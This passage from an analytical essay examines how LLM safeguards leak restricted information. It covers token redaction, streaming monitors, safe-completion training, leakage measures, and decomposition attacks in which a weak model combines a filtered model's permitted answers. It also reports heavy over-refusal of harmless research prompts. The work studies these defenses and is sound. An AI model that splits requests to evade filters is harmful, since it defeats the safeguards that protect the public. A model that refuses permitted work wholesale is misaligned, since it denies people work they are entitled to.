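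Four scoops of 50 grams make 200 grams, so the customer now knows the secret amount. The model wrote "fourth" because its copy of the recipe listed 200 grams. If the copy had listed 150, the model would have written "third". A customer who first thought 100, 150, 200 and 250 grams were equally likely had two bits of uncertainty, and the word "fourth" removes both.

If "200" was the only token labelled harmful, HiddenGuard would have perfect precision and recall on this recipe. It is understandable that the router did not redact "fourth", an ordinary word in an ordinary instruction.

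This weakness is an inference from the algorithm. The preprint didn't test whether readers could recover the deleted words, so nobody knows how often later text gives them away. Two papers on privacy give reason to expect that it sometimes does. Jeon and colleagues found that masking left many sensitive facts inferable in emails and essays. According to *Selective Token-Level Cryptographic Redaction for Privacy-Preserving Clinical Deployment of Large Language Models* (2026), which concerns medical records, readers may also reconstruct deleted text from its context. Its own method replaces sensitive words with encrypted stand-ins, but the surrounding text can still support statistical guesses about them. A chatbot's instructions, however, may contain more or fewer clues than an email.

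The system could instead replace the token 200 with [REDACTED] in the text the model continues from, so later steps could not follow from the original token. But the model might lose track of the recipe, or work out the same amount again from the customer's question and reveal it in a later step.

The markers also reveal a little about the deleted text. The algorithm prints one marker for each deleted token, so a reader can count them. Llama 2 treats each digit as a separate token, so its users would see three markers in place of "200" and know that the amount was at least 100 grams. Printing a single marker for each deleted passage would hide the token count.

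Mei and colleagues offer a mathematical argument that HiddenGuard preserves the harmless part of an answer. It concerns the mutual information between the harmless tokens and the output, the same measure that Bland, Iyer and Levchenko used for the gaps in court files. The corresponding question about safety is how large

I(H; O)

is, where H is the deleted text and O is what the user sees. The preprint gives no upper limit for this quantity. Another of its theorems says that the system strikes the best possible balance between safety and usefulness, but it assumes that the router identifies every harmful token correctly. The cake recipe satisfies that assumption and still reveals the amount of sugar.

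### Stopping, refusing or writing a safer answer

A model that always stops at a harmful word can't reveal that word in later text. Three other approaches rely on this in different ways, and each leaves something else visible.

| Approach | What the user sees if it works | What the user sees if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting words | Everything except the flagged words | Missed words, with their context |
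| Stopping midway | The answer up to the stop | The whole answer |
| Refusing | A refusal | The whole answer |
| Writing a safer answer | General guidance | Some of the restricted details |

Li and colleagues' Streaming Content Monitor scores each token as the model generates it and stops the answer once it has flagged a set number of tokens as harmful. The researchers trained and tested it on about 29,000 pairs of requests and answers. The largest version caught 97 percent of harmful answers and wrongly stopped about 2 percent of harmless ones. That would be far too many false alarms for a commercial chatbot, but more than a third of the harmless answers in the dataset were replies to harmful requests, and such replies are presumably harder to judge than ordinary traffic.

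On average, the monitor read the first 18 percent of a harmful answer's tokens before stopping it. It caught about half of the harmful answers within the first 10 percent of their tokens and more than 80 percent of them within the first 30 percent, but in the worst case it stopped only at the very end. In a 500-word answer, 18 percent is about 90 words, which a user watching the answer appear has already read. Those words may be just an introduction if the answer is an essay, but a recipe usually begins with its ingredients, so the user might learn every quantity and miss only the instructions.

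The company running the monitor can choose k. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased precision from about 0.84 to 0.98, so the monitor stopped fewer harmless answers, but recall fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. A higher k also lets more flagged words through before the monitor stops the answer. Holding back the whole answer until a checker has read it would avoid showing the start of a harmful answer, but every user would have to wait.

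Refusal is the safest response to a dangerous question if the model recognises the danger, because it reveals none of the answer. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, reports a case in which refusal training failed. The company's o3 model refused one version of a technical question but fully answered another that asked for exactly the same information in more neutral words.

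Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, judges the answer instead of the user's apparent intent. The model learns to choose between answering in full, giving only general guidance, and declining while suggesting alternatives. During training, one grader scores the answer's helpfulness, h, and another scores its safety, s, both from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

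The table applies this to the bakery's secret recipe, with invented scores.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full recipe | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| A bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| How sugar affects a cake, with no amounts | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| The same, with a rough range for the amount | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

A dangerous answer gets no reward however helpful it is, and a bare refusal gets little. The last row shows that multiplying the scores lets a large gain in helpfulness outweigh a minor violation, even though Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly obeying the safety policy. Whether this happens in practice depends on how heavily the safety grader penalizes borderline answers.

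The researchers tested the method on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 points on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 is also newer and more capable, they then trained two otherwise similar models for a fairer comparison, one with refusals and one with safe-completions. The safe-completion model was safer on prompts with unclear intent and about equally safe on the rest. Human reviewers judged a separate sample about illegal activity without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90 percent of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87 percent for the refusal model, and found its answers more helpful in 53 percent of comparisons and less helpful in 30 percent.

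When safe-completion models did give unsafe answers, the answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, a grader rated 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. Of these evaluations, this one comes closest to measuring residual harm, because the grader rated how harmful the visible text was as well as whether it broke a rule. However, the grader was a language model estimating the likely harm, and no one in the test attempted a task using the answers.

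For the bakery, an answer written without the amount of sugar has an advantage over one with the amount deleted, because its later steps don't have to be consistent with a hidden number. But safe-completions deliberately leave general information visible. For example, OpenAI's policy allows a broad overview of common car theft methods unless the user states an intention to do harm. In the controlled comparison, safe answers to malicious prompts became more helpful by over a point on a four-point scale. Some of that extra help is warnings and lawful alternatives, but some may be information that a bare refusal would have withheld.

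OpenAI seems to have kept the approach, since its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes that model's safety measures as similar to those of earlier models in the series. *ALTSTEER* (2026) proposes a more cautious compromise, in which the model still refuses but explains why and offers constructive alternatives. This should reveal less of the original answer than a general overview would, although the explanation can show which part of a request the model considers dangerous.

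The graders in OpenAI's tests judged each answer separately, so the results don't measure how much a user could learn by asking narrower questions after getting a general overview.

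## Measuring what a series of permitted answers reveals

The answers to Maya's three questions about the office party were each harmless, but together they revealed the party. We can measure how much a set of answers reveals by comparing what Maya believed before she asked with what she believed afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, first posted in July 2024. It built on their 2023 paper, *LLM Censorship*, which argued that permitted answers could be combined to get past almost any filter but gave no way to measure how much a given set of answers contributed.

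### Forbidden texts made of permitted parts

The 2023 argument starts from the observation that any forbidden text w consists of smaller pieces, e₁ to eₙ, arranged in some structure S:

w = S(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ).

If the pieces are small enough, each of them is harmless. The smallest are single letters, which a model must be allowed to write to be useful. A user can ask for each piece in a new conversation, and a filter that checks one piece at a time has no access to S. Glukhov and colleagues called such requests "mosaic prompts", a name that recalls the mosaic theory of intelligence secrets.

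The researchers acknowledged a weakness in the argument that the letters also show. Someone who collects a forbidden text letter by letter must already know which letters to ask for, so they learn nothing from the model. The method helps only a user who knows how the parts fit together but lacks some of them. The researchers thought the practical risk had to be assessed case by case.

They also considered the strictest filter that leaves a model any use, one that permits only two replies, such as "yes" and "no". Computers store every text as a string of ones and zeros, so enough yes-or-no replies could convey any text if the questions are unrestricted. Only a filter that always gives the same reply would prevent this. A provider could instead approve a fixed list of replies in advance, but it would also have to check combinations of them. A list of 1,000 replies contains about 166 million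 sets of three.

In a revised version, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), the researchers conceded that they had concentrated on worst cases, some of which might not matter in practice. They still expected mosaic prompts to work reliably, and called for defences that would hold against adversaries with limited abilities. Their next paper limits only the number of questions an adversary can ask.

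### Forbidden outputs and forbidden beliefs

A security adversary tries to get a forbidden output from the model. The adversary scores 1 if the model's answer is in the set of forbidden outputs and 0 if it isn't, so anyone who has the answer and the set can work out the score. The model counts as secure only if every possible question scores 0.

An inferential adversary wants to learn a forbidden fact and asks up to k permitted questions. The score is how much the answers change the adversary's belief about that fact, so it depends on what the adversary already knew. This score can disagree with the first measure in either direction. Maya learned the secret while scoring 0 on the first measure. If she had already known about the party and then tricked the assistant into announcing it, she would have scored 1 on the first measure and 0 on this one.

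### The leakage formula

Let p₀ be the adversary's belief in the correct answer beforehand, as a probability, and p₁ the belief afterwards. Glukhov and colleagues define the leakage as

p₁ × ln(p₁ / p₀),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The result is in nats, a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.

The logarithm is multiplied by the final belief to account for how sure the adversary ends up. The logarithm alone measures only how many times more likely the answer now seems, so it is the same for a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as for a rise from 0.001 to 0.009, because both are ninefold. Yet the first adversary is now fairly sure of the answer, while the second still thinks it almost certainly wrong. The first two rows of the table show how the multiplication separates these cases.

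| Belief before | Belief after | Logarithm alone | Leakage in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.98 |
| 0.001 | 0.009 | 2.20 | 0.02 |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 3.40 | 1.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.68 |

The adversary in the third row was already nearly sure and so gained little, which is how a measure of misuse uplift should behave. The last two rows are harder to accept, because an adversary who reaches 0.3 is still more likely to be wrong than right, yet scores higher than one who went from an even chance to near certainty. The formula measures how much an adversary has learned, which is only part of how dangerous they have become. A provider worried about people acting on a dangerous fact might well fear the second adversary more.

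If a harmful question has several forbidden answers, the formula adds up the leakage for all of them and ignores the other answers. If the assistant convinces Maya that her colleagues are going to a football match, her certainty increases but the leakage is zero. Ordinary mutual information, which Bland, Iyer and Levchenko used for the gaps in court files, would count that increase as a leak. The researchers who designed the formula deliberately excluded harmless conclusions because a provider has no reason to stop people from reaching them.

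### Adding up several answers

A provider has to choose its safeguards before it knows what anyone will ask. Glukhov and colleagues therefore average the leakage over the answers a model might give, and then take the worst case over the questions an adversary might ask and the beliefs an adversary might start with. A safeguard meets a limit of ε if the average leakage from a single answer never exceeds ε, even in that worst case. For k answers they give the bound

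total leakage ≤ kε + D,

where D measures how far the answers depend on one another once the truth is fixed. If D is zero, ten answers with a limit of 0.05 each can leak at most 0.5 in total.

D is zero when the truth alone determines every answer. It is positive if, for example, an assistant gives a random number in one reply and the hour of the party plus that number in the next. Neither number means much alone, but subtracting the first from the second gives the hour.

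The bound can fail even when D is zero. Suppose Maya knows that her colleagues are all busy on Saturday. She thinks there is a 10 percent chance of a party for her, a 45 percent chance that they are going to a football match, and a 45 percent chance that they are going to a wedding. She is allowed to ask the assistant whether they are going to the match and whether they are going to the wedding, and it answers truthfully.

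One "no" raises her belief in the party only from 10 to 18 percent. Averaged over the answers she might receive, either question alone leaks 0.06 nats, so the bound for both is 0.12. But two "no"s rule out everything except the party. That happens one time in ten and raises her belief from 10 to 100 percent, so the average leakage is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 nats, almost twice the bound.

The mistake comes near the end of the proof, and the version that Glukhov and colleagues presented at the ICLR conference in 2025 repeats it. They drop a term because they treat it as an ordinary mutual information, which can't be negative, but this term can be negative because their measure averages only over forbidden conclusions. The bound does hold if the provider counts everything a reader learns, forbidden or not. However, that repair would require the provider to limit harmless learning too, which the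 formula was designed to avoid.

The bound also requires the provider to know k. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that a service cannot see answers people pool outside it, so counting the answers one adversary holds needs an extra assumption or independent evidence.

### Answering only some of the time

Glukhov and colleagues describe a simple defence that meets the limit for a single answer. Let W be the average leakage from one answer in the worst case, with no safeguard. The model returns its real answer with probability

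t = ε / W

and otherwise sends an empty reply. (If W is already below the limit, it always answers.) Suppose the worst case leaks 0.5 and the limit is 0.05. Then t is 0.1, so the model returns one answer in ten and the average leakage falls to 0.05.

An honest user also gets only one answer in ten. If an empty reply is worthless, the model keeps a tenth of its usefulness, so under this defence usefulness falls in exact proportion to the leakage allowed. The loss grows with the number of questions. If a total leakage of 0.05 has to cover ten questions, each answer may leak only 0.005 and the model can return one answer in a hundred, and even that rate relies on the additive bound.

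The limit applies to an average, and an adversary who gets a real answer gets all of it. If attempts are independent, asking the same thing ten times gives a 65 percent chance of at least one real answer. The researchers offered the scheme to show what a guaranteed defence might look like and moved it to an appendix in the conference version.

To set t, the provider must know W, which is probably the most demanding assumption in the theory. Whether a fact reveals a secret depends on what the reader already knows, which was also the difficulty with the mosaic theory. If the provider allows for every belief an adversary could conceivably hold, almost any answer might be decisive, and the model can say very little. Ruling out unusual beliefs lets the model say more, but the guarantee then doesn't cover an adversary who holds one of them, and the theory includes no method for deciding which beliefs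 to rule out.

The proof also assumes that an empty reply reveals nothing. That is reasonable in this scheme, because the model answers or stays silent at random, regardless of the answer's content. Ordinary filters refuse because of the content, so a refusal can be a clue. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) gives the example of a refusal whose wording may show whether the model has the information. Even random silence would be informative if the provider used it only on sensitive subjects, since users could identify those subjects from the empty replies.

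### A ceiling on usefulness

Another defence might do better than random silence, so the researchers also proved a more general result. Treat an honest user as somebody who wants to become more certain about a question of their own, and let U be the average information they gain from one answer. Under any safeguard that meets the limit ε,

U ≤ ε + H + P.

H is the uncertainty that would remain about the honest question if one already knew the answer to the harmful one. P is the information the model's answer gives towards permitted conclusions about the harmful question. The inequality holds for every harmful question the provider wants to guard against, so the upper limit is the lowest total among them.

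Suppose a colleague wants the back room of the Italian place for a farewell dinner, and the room is taken only on the night of Maya's party. Knowing whether the party is on a given evening settles whether the room is free then, so H is zero. The assistant can therefore say very little about an evening when the room is taken. If it always answers when the room is free, its silence about the remaining evening reveals the party, even though each answer points only to the permitted conclusion that there is no party that evening.

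This result concerns a single answer, so the faulty bound does not affect it. However, it does not fully support the researchers' remark that proper defences "will inevitably sacrifice utility for benign users". If an honest question has little to do with any harmful one, H is large and the ceiling may be too high to matter. This loss of utility is unavoidable only where honest and harmful questions largely share an answer. Such overlap may be common in biology or computer security, but the theorem can't show how common.

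Experiments suggest that removing hazardous knowledge from a model can severely reduce its other knowledge, and that better methods can limit this loss. According to *Mark, Don't Erase* (2026), training a 14-billion-parameter model to refuse cut its accuracy on hazardous biology questions to 1.9 percent, but also halved its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, to 47.9. The paper's own method, token inoculation, kept more neighbouring and general knowledge than the alternatives did at the same accuracy on hazardous questions.

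*Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) models the conflict as a game between an attacker and a defender who both receive help from an AI. It concludes that an AI without situational awareness cannot give the defender the greatest possible help without also doing the greatest possible harm. But in some cases an AI that chooses which information to reveal can fully help the defender without helping the attacker at all. The trade-off is therefore most severe for a system that cannot distinguish attacker from defender, such as a filter that checks a single answer with no information about who asked for it.

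A model that gets better at permitted questions can also make a forbidden conclusion easier to recover, if the evidence for it is already scattered among the permitted answers. Liao and colleagues prove that a model reaches a forbidden conclusion with a probability of at least e^(−L), where L is its average error in predicting that conclusion from a series of permitted questions. If the error falls from 3 to 1, this minimum probability rises from 5 to 37 percent.

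### The experiment of 2024

Glukhov and colleagues tested the theory by having a weaker model answer multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and chemistry with help from a larger model protected by filters. The questions came from WMDP, a public test meant as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. The researchers kept only those that a filter would have blocked if asked directly, 35 on biology and 64 on chemistry. They measured how much probability the weaker model gave the right answer before and after consulting the larger one. They also compared splitting each question into harmless parts with using one established jailbreak.

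Split questions leaked more than the jailbreak in all four comparisons. Average leakage ranged from 0.38 to 0.95 for split questions and from 0.16 to 0.43 for the jailbreak. If the researchers used natural logarithms, a rise in belief from 25 to about 81 percent on a single question would give a leakage of 0.95. Three of the differences were statistically significant, but the fourth could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.317).

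The conference version repeated the comparison with 744 questions, including some on computer security, and with several protected models. Splitting again leaked more on average, and it still worked on a model that had undergone unlearning, a process meant to remove hazardous knowledge. This was a weak test of unlearning because the researchers lacked the resources to tune the process for that model. Splitting failed on some questions that asked for a single fact, because no set of simpler questions led to it.

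The results are evidence that information can pass through a filter in permitted answers, but much weaker evidence about how dangerous this is. The researchers note in the conference version that experts had not considered the WMDP questions explicitly dangerous, so the filters were not necessarily blocking harmful information. The multiple-choice format also helps the adversary by supplying a short list of candidate answers, one of which is right. Somebody planning real harm would have to think of the candidates first and then carry out the work, which can require the kind of laboratory skill that was central to the debate over the bird flu papers.

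Comparing beliefs before and after gives the experiment a baseline, which most jailbreak tests lack. But the baseline is the weaker model on its own, and a real adversary can also search the web, so some of the measured leakage may be information that was easy to find elsewhere. The models also date from 2024, and models and their filters have changed a great deal since.

### The parallel with privacy

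The researchers compare filtering a model's answers with early attempts to protect personal data. Organisations used to remove names from a dataset before releasing it, assuming this made the people in it anonymous. But the remaining details were sometimes unique in combination, and anyone with a second source of information could work out who they described. Blocking direct questions has a similar weakness, because someone can combine the answers a model does give to work out a secret.

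Differential privacy, which the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork introduced in 2006, replaced that assumption with a guarantee. It limits how much any one person's data can change the probability of any result:

P(result with the person's data) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it).

A small ε means that an observer can learn almost nothing about whether the person took part. Data holders achieve this by adding random noise, and they can sum the ε values of successive releases to limit the total loss of privacy.

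Surveys had long used randomness in a similar way. Suppose a manager wants to know how many of 100 employees have taken food from the office fridge. Each employee tosses a coin in private, says "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. About 50 will say "yes" because of the coin. If 60 say "yes" in total, then about 10 of the 50 who told the truth took food, which suggests that roughly 20 percent of the whole staff did. A single "yes" doesn't prove that an employee took food, because the coin may have decided the answer. Glukhov and colleagues adapted their one-answer-in-ten defence from a related survey method that Naurang Mangat published in 1994.

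The parallel explains why a safeguard has to consider combinations and outside knowledge, but the theory doesn't fully apply to chatbots. In the survey, the secret is about one person and the useful fact is about the whole group, so the noise hides the secret but averages out across the group. With a chatbot, the same sentence may be both dangerous and useful, and an honest user who receives nine empty replies can't average them to recover the information.

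Another difference is that differential privacy's guarantee holds whatever the observer already knows, while the limit on leakage holds only for the beliefs the provider thought to include. Privacy researchers therefore avoid the problem that makes W so hard to find.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) replaces the unknown beliefs with a test in which an adversary tries to guess a hidden yes-or-no fact from a model's harmless replies to k questions. The adversary first studies how the same public model's replies vary with such facts. Because the adversary sees only the text of the replies, the measured leakage is a lower bound on what someone with access to the model's internals could extract.

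### How many questions an adversary needs

A provider can also turn the calculation round and ask how many questions an adversary would need if each reply leaked a given amount. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, propose the bound

N ≥ log₂(1/δ) / I,

where N is the number of questions, δ is the tolerated chance of failure and I is the number of bits that one reply leaks about the target. It is meant to cover adversaries who choose each question in the light of earlier replies, which the additive bound of Glukhov and colleagues does not.

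The formula can't be a strict minimum. A plain answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit, and one question is enough to get it, but with δ at one in a thousand the formula gives a minimum of ten questions. It is a sensible rule of thumb for small, noisy leaks, and the experiments support it. On seven models, doubling the leakage roughly halved the number of questions that an adaptive attack needed. Attackers needed about a thousand questions when they could see only the model's answers, about a hundred when they could also see the probabilities it assigned to its words, and a few dozen when they could read its reasoning.

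A provider can therefore make an adversary's work take much longer by showing less, without blocking any answers. However, Kaneko and Baldwin tested attempts to extract hidden instructions, jailbreak models and recover text that a model had been made to forget. Their adversaries wanted particular outputs, so the figures don't measure how many harmless questions it would take to piece together a harmful answer.

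## Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses: how much permitted answers help with refused tasks

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that combining a capable model that refuses harmful requests with a weak model that doesn't can enable misuse that neither enables alone. On 300 tasks that called for code with a deliberate security flaw, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2 70B succeeded on 43 percent as a pair and on about 3 percent or less separately. A different weak model, Mistral 7B, succeeded on 24 percent alone and 50 percent with Claude's help. Claude therefore added about 25 percentage points in the pair with Mistral, compared with 40 in the pair with Llama.

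Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, built a test to measure that contribution, called Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses. They revised the paper in 2026 and added results for GPT-5. In their set-up, the strong model runs on its provider's computers and refuses harmful requests. The weak model runs on the adversary's own computer, has no safeguards, and represents the means already available. Misuse uplift is then

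uplift = success rate with the strong model − success rate of the weak model alone.

Success here means choosing the right answer to a multiple-choice question. This measure is cruder than Glukhov and colleagues' leakage in nats, but easier to interpret.

### Which questions can show uplift

A question can reveal uplift only if it meets three conditions. It must be too hard for the weak model, because otherwise the adversary doesn't need help. The strong model must refuse it, because otherwise the adversary could get the answer by asking. A strong model without safeguards must be able to answer it, because failure on an impossible question would not show whether the safeguards work.

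Existing tests met at most two of these conditions. Qwen2.5-7B, the small downloadable model used as the weak model in most of the experiments, could already do more than 90 percent of the tasks in HarmBench, a common collection of harmful requests. Two Claude models answered more than 99.9 percent of the questions in WMDP, the test that Glukhov and colleagues had used, without refusing. Brown and colleagues also object that newer models don't refuse the example tasks of Jones and colleagues. That is a reason not to reuse those tasks, but it doesn't undermine the original result, because the Claude 3 models in that experiment nearly always refused them.

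To get suitable questions, Brown and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write new ones based on WMDP's biology section and then filtered them with other models.

| Stage | Questions left |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 4,800 |
| Strong models without safeguards all gave the same answer | 4,042 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused to answer | 1,227 |
| Weak models were wrong in at least four of five attempts | 50 |

The paper's appendix gives a different starting total of 7,500 candidates across three rounds. The discrepancy doesn't affect the results on the final 50, but the share of candidates that survived could be 0.7 percent instead of 1 percent.

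The last filter removed 96 percent of the questions that reached it. If the weak models had guessed at random among the four options, they would have been wrong at least four times out of five on about 63 percent of the questions, and nearly 800 would have survived. Claude therefore seems to have refused mostly questions whose answers a free model could already pick out.

However, a model can pick the right option without knowing the answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that three models correctly answered 405 of WMDP's biology questions, or 32 percent, when shown only the answer options. The weak models may have used similar clues. If so, the last filter also helped by removing most of the questions whose options made the answer obvious.

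### Results for GPT-5 and older models

GPT-5 answered correctly 1.3 percent of the time when asked the 50 questions directly. This is below the roughly 25 percent expected from guessing because refusals count as wrong answers. When the weak model combined GPT-5's answers to separate, permitted questions, it answered the same 50 questions correctly about 45 to 51 percent of the time.

GPT-5's permitted answers gave an uplift of somewhere between 12 and 23 points. This is the difference between the 45 to 51 percent scored with those answers and the 28 to 33 percent, approximately, that the weak model scored without any strong model. Using the 1.3 percent scored on direct questions as the baseline would greatly overstate the uplift, because an adversary whom GPT-5 refuses can still guess or ask the weak model.

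GPT-5 also did better than most earlier models. With answers from six older models, the same approach succeeded between 46 percent (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and 81 percent (o3-mini) of the time. Safe-completion training, which OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, may be part of the reason, but the experiment can't separate its effect from that of other changes.

Brown and colleagues conclude that combining permitted answers outperformed the best jailbreaks. Their figures for the six older models don't really support this. Their own version of the decomposition attack and the most successful of the four jailbreak methods both averaged 66.6 percent. That jailbreak was 12 points ahead on o1-preview and 12 points behind on o3. The advantage of permitted answers is more that the requests are hard to detect.

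A smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions showed less uplift than the biology questions, partly because the strong models refused fewer of the cybersecurity ones.

### Where the gain comes from

Dividing a problem into parts can help a model reason, so the scores might have risen even if the strong model's knowledge had contributed nothing. The researchers checked this on WMDP questions, which they treated as harmless because strong models answer them freely. Splitting these questions lowered accuracy compared with asking the strong model directly, so the gain on the refused questions doesn't come from splitting itself.

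The comparison without a strong model supports the same conclusion. When the weak model split the questions and answered all the parts itself, it still scored little better than chance, so the improvement came from the strong model's answers.

The check on harmless questions also shows that refusals reduce the adversary's success. On the 50 biology questions, the unguarded strong models would by definition score close to 100 percent, because they supplied the answer key. An adversary limited to GPT-5's permitted answers scored about half that. A safeguard that halves an adversary's success on the hardest questions is worth having, even if the adversary still gets a good deal of help.

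### Starting with a better free model

Because Qwen2.5-7B was a small model even in 2025, Brown and colleagues repeated the test with four much larger downloadable models. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Downloadable model | Alone | With GPT-5 | With Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 34 | 71 | 81 |
| Kimi K2 | 50 | 76 | 83 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 68 | 78 | 88 |
| Qwen3 235B | 73 | 73 | 85 |

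The larger Qwen2.5 model scored 68 percent with no help, well above the smaller Qwen2.5 model's score with help from GPT-5. So the 50 questions were too hard for the weak models used in the filter, but not for every model an adversary could download. For Qwen3, the uplift from GPT-5 was zero.

Llama and Kimi gained more, but largely because they refused many of the questions when answering without help. Their low unaided scores therefore reflect refusals as well as missing knowledge, which breaks the assumption that the weak model has no safeguards. Bengio and colleagues note that people can disable such safeguards by retraining the model. An adversary who did this would start from a higher score, so the measured uplift would be smaller.

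Brown and colleagues give three reasons why their test would remain useful even if free models caught up. First, a provider's hardware may run a model a hundred times faster than the adversary's. The benchmark can't test this argument, because it counts only correct answers. Second, two models may be good at different things. Qwen3's rise from 73 to 85 percent with Gemini's help is some evidence for that, although the margin of error was about 6 points. Third, a weak model can serve as a cheap, imperfect stand-in for a person without expertise.

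### Uplift in people

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) also measured uplift in people directly, by comparing novices who could use language models with novices who had only the internet. The participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, some of which took up to 13 hours. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Experts with only the internet had also worked on four of the sets, and the novices with models did better than the experts on three of them.

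This baseline is more realistic than a small model without web access. But a ratio gives little indication of the gain in percentage points, since rises from 5 to 21 percent and from 20 to 83 percent would both be about fourfold.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so weak users may not get the most out of a strong model. 89.6 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards. The benchmark starts from questions that strong models refuse, but most of these novices seem to have run into few such refusals. If that is typical, much of the help people get from models doesn't require a decomposition attack.

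Both studies measure answers on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) points out that benchmarks leave out the hands-on skill needed to carry out a laboratory procedure.

### Fifty questions and their answer key

With 50 questions and a success rate near one half, the margin of error can be as large as 14 points either way. Repeating each question reduces the noise in a model's answers but doesn't make the sample of questions larger. The difference between 45 and 51 percent is three questions.

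The answer key is a bigger worry, because an answer counted as correct if several strong models agreed on it, and models often agree on mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict, and that this was more common among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average.

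The last filter could have made this worse, because it kept the questions on which weak models disagreed with the key, and they may have disagreed because the key was wrong. If 2 percent of the 1,227 agreed answers were mistaken, that would be about 25 questions, and all 25 would have ended up in the final set of 50 if the weak models chose other options on them. The real number is probably lower, since weak models share many of the strong models' mistakes. But any such question inflates the measured danger, because the adversary gets credit for a false answer.

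Brown and colleagues offer some evidence that the questions are hard because they require skill in biology. Across ten models, scores on the benchmark closely followed general ability in biology, with a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means the two rankings are identical. The correlation for WMDP was 0.11. But the researchers had selected questions on which strong models agreed and weak models failed, so a high correlation was likely whether or not the answer key was right. A review by biologists would be better evidence. The researchers share the questions only with people who apply for access, which is sensible for dangerous material but makes errors harder for outsiders to find.

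The multiple-choice format probably helps the adversary too, as it did in Glukhov and colleagues' experiment. It also tests one answer at a time, while someone planning real harm would need many correct answers in a row. If each of five steps had an independent 50 percent chance of being right, the whole plan would be right about 3 percent of the time.

### Newer models

A later experiment, in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), avoids the problems with the answer key and the list of options. It used hard puzzles from Cybench, a cybersecurity test, whose solutions a program can check. On its own, the downloadable model gpt-oss-120b solved none of them. When it supervised copies of GPT-5.2 that did not know the full task, it solved between 36.7 and 40.0 percent.

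That would be an uplift of nearly 40 points, roughly double the figure for GPT-5 in biology. But gpt-oss-120b had a simpler set-up when it worked alone than when it supervised, which may account for some of the gain. The researchers also don't argue that models should refuse these puzzles, and they had GPT-5.2 attempt them directly for comparison. The result shows that a weak model can direct a stronger one on work beyond the weak model's ability, but it doesn't show how much this helps with tasks the stronger model refuses.

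In biology, some newer models may give an adversary much less to combine because they refuse so many requests. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave each model 12 harmless research prompts, five times each. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 percent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 percent. A model that refuses as often as Opus 4.7 should be a poor source of permitted answers, but it is also nearly useless to an honest biologist. Many models are not this strict. Mistral Large 3 refused only 0.6 percent of all the prompts in the test, including the more sensitive ones.

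### Detecting harmful requests and harmful users

Brown and colleagues also tested whether a provider could detect the requests without refusing so much. They scored each detector by the area under the curve, or AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful request looks more suspicious to the detector than a randomly chosen harmless one:

AUC = P(score of a harmful request > score of a harmless request).

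Suppose a filter gives suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4 to two of Maya's questions about her party, and 0.5 and 0.1 to two innocent questions from her colleagues. If we pair each of Maya's questions with each of her colleagues', hers has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect filter would get 1, and one that gave random scores would get 0.5 on average.

Llama Guard, a widely available filter, scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but 0.60 on split requests. After further training on examples of each, it scored 0.89 on jailbreaks and 0.76 on split requests.

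A filter that scores 0.60 may still be judging individual requests well. The researchers labelled a request harmful if it came from one of the refused questions, however innocent it was on its own. If all of these requests were innocent on their own, a filter that judged each one correctly would rank them no higher than ordinary questions and would score about 0.5.

The researchers' own defence therefore judges users. For each user, the provider keeps a short record of the requests that a filter rated most suspicious. When a new request arrives, a language model reads it together with the record and decides whether they suggest misuse. If so, the provider flags the user and refuses further requests. The researchers assumed that the model could read only about 30 requests at a time. If the record kept the latest requests instead, a day's ordinary work would soon push out anything relevant.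 The defence works only if harmful requests look at least slightly more suspicious than the rest, as the scores above 0.5 suggest they do.

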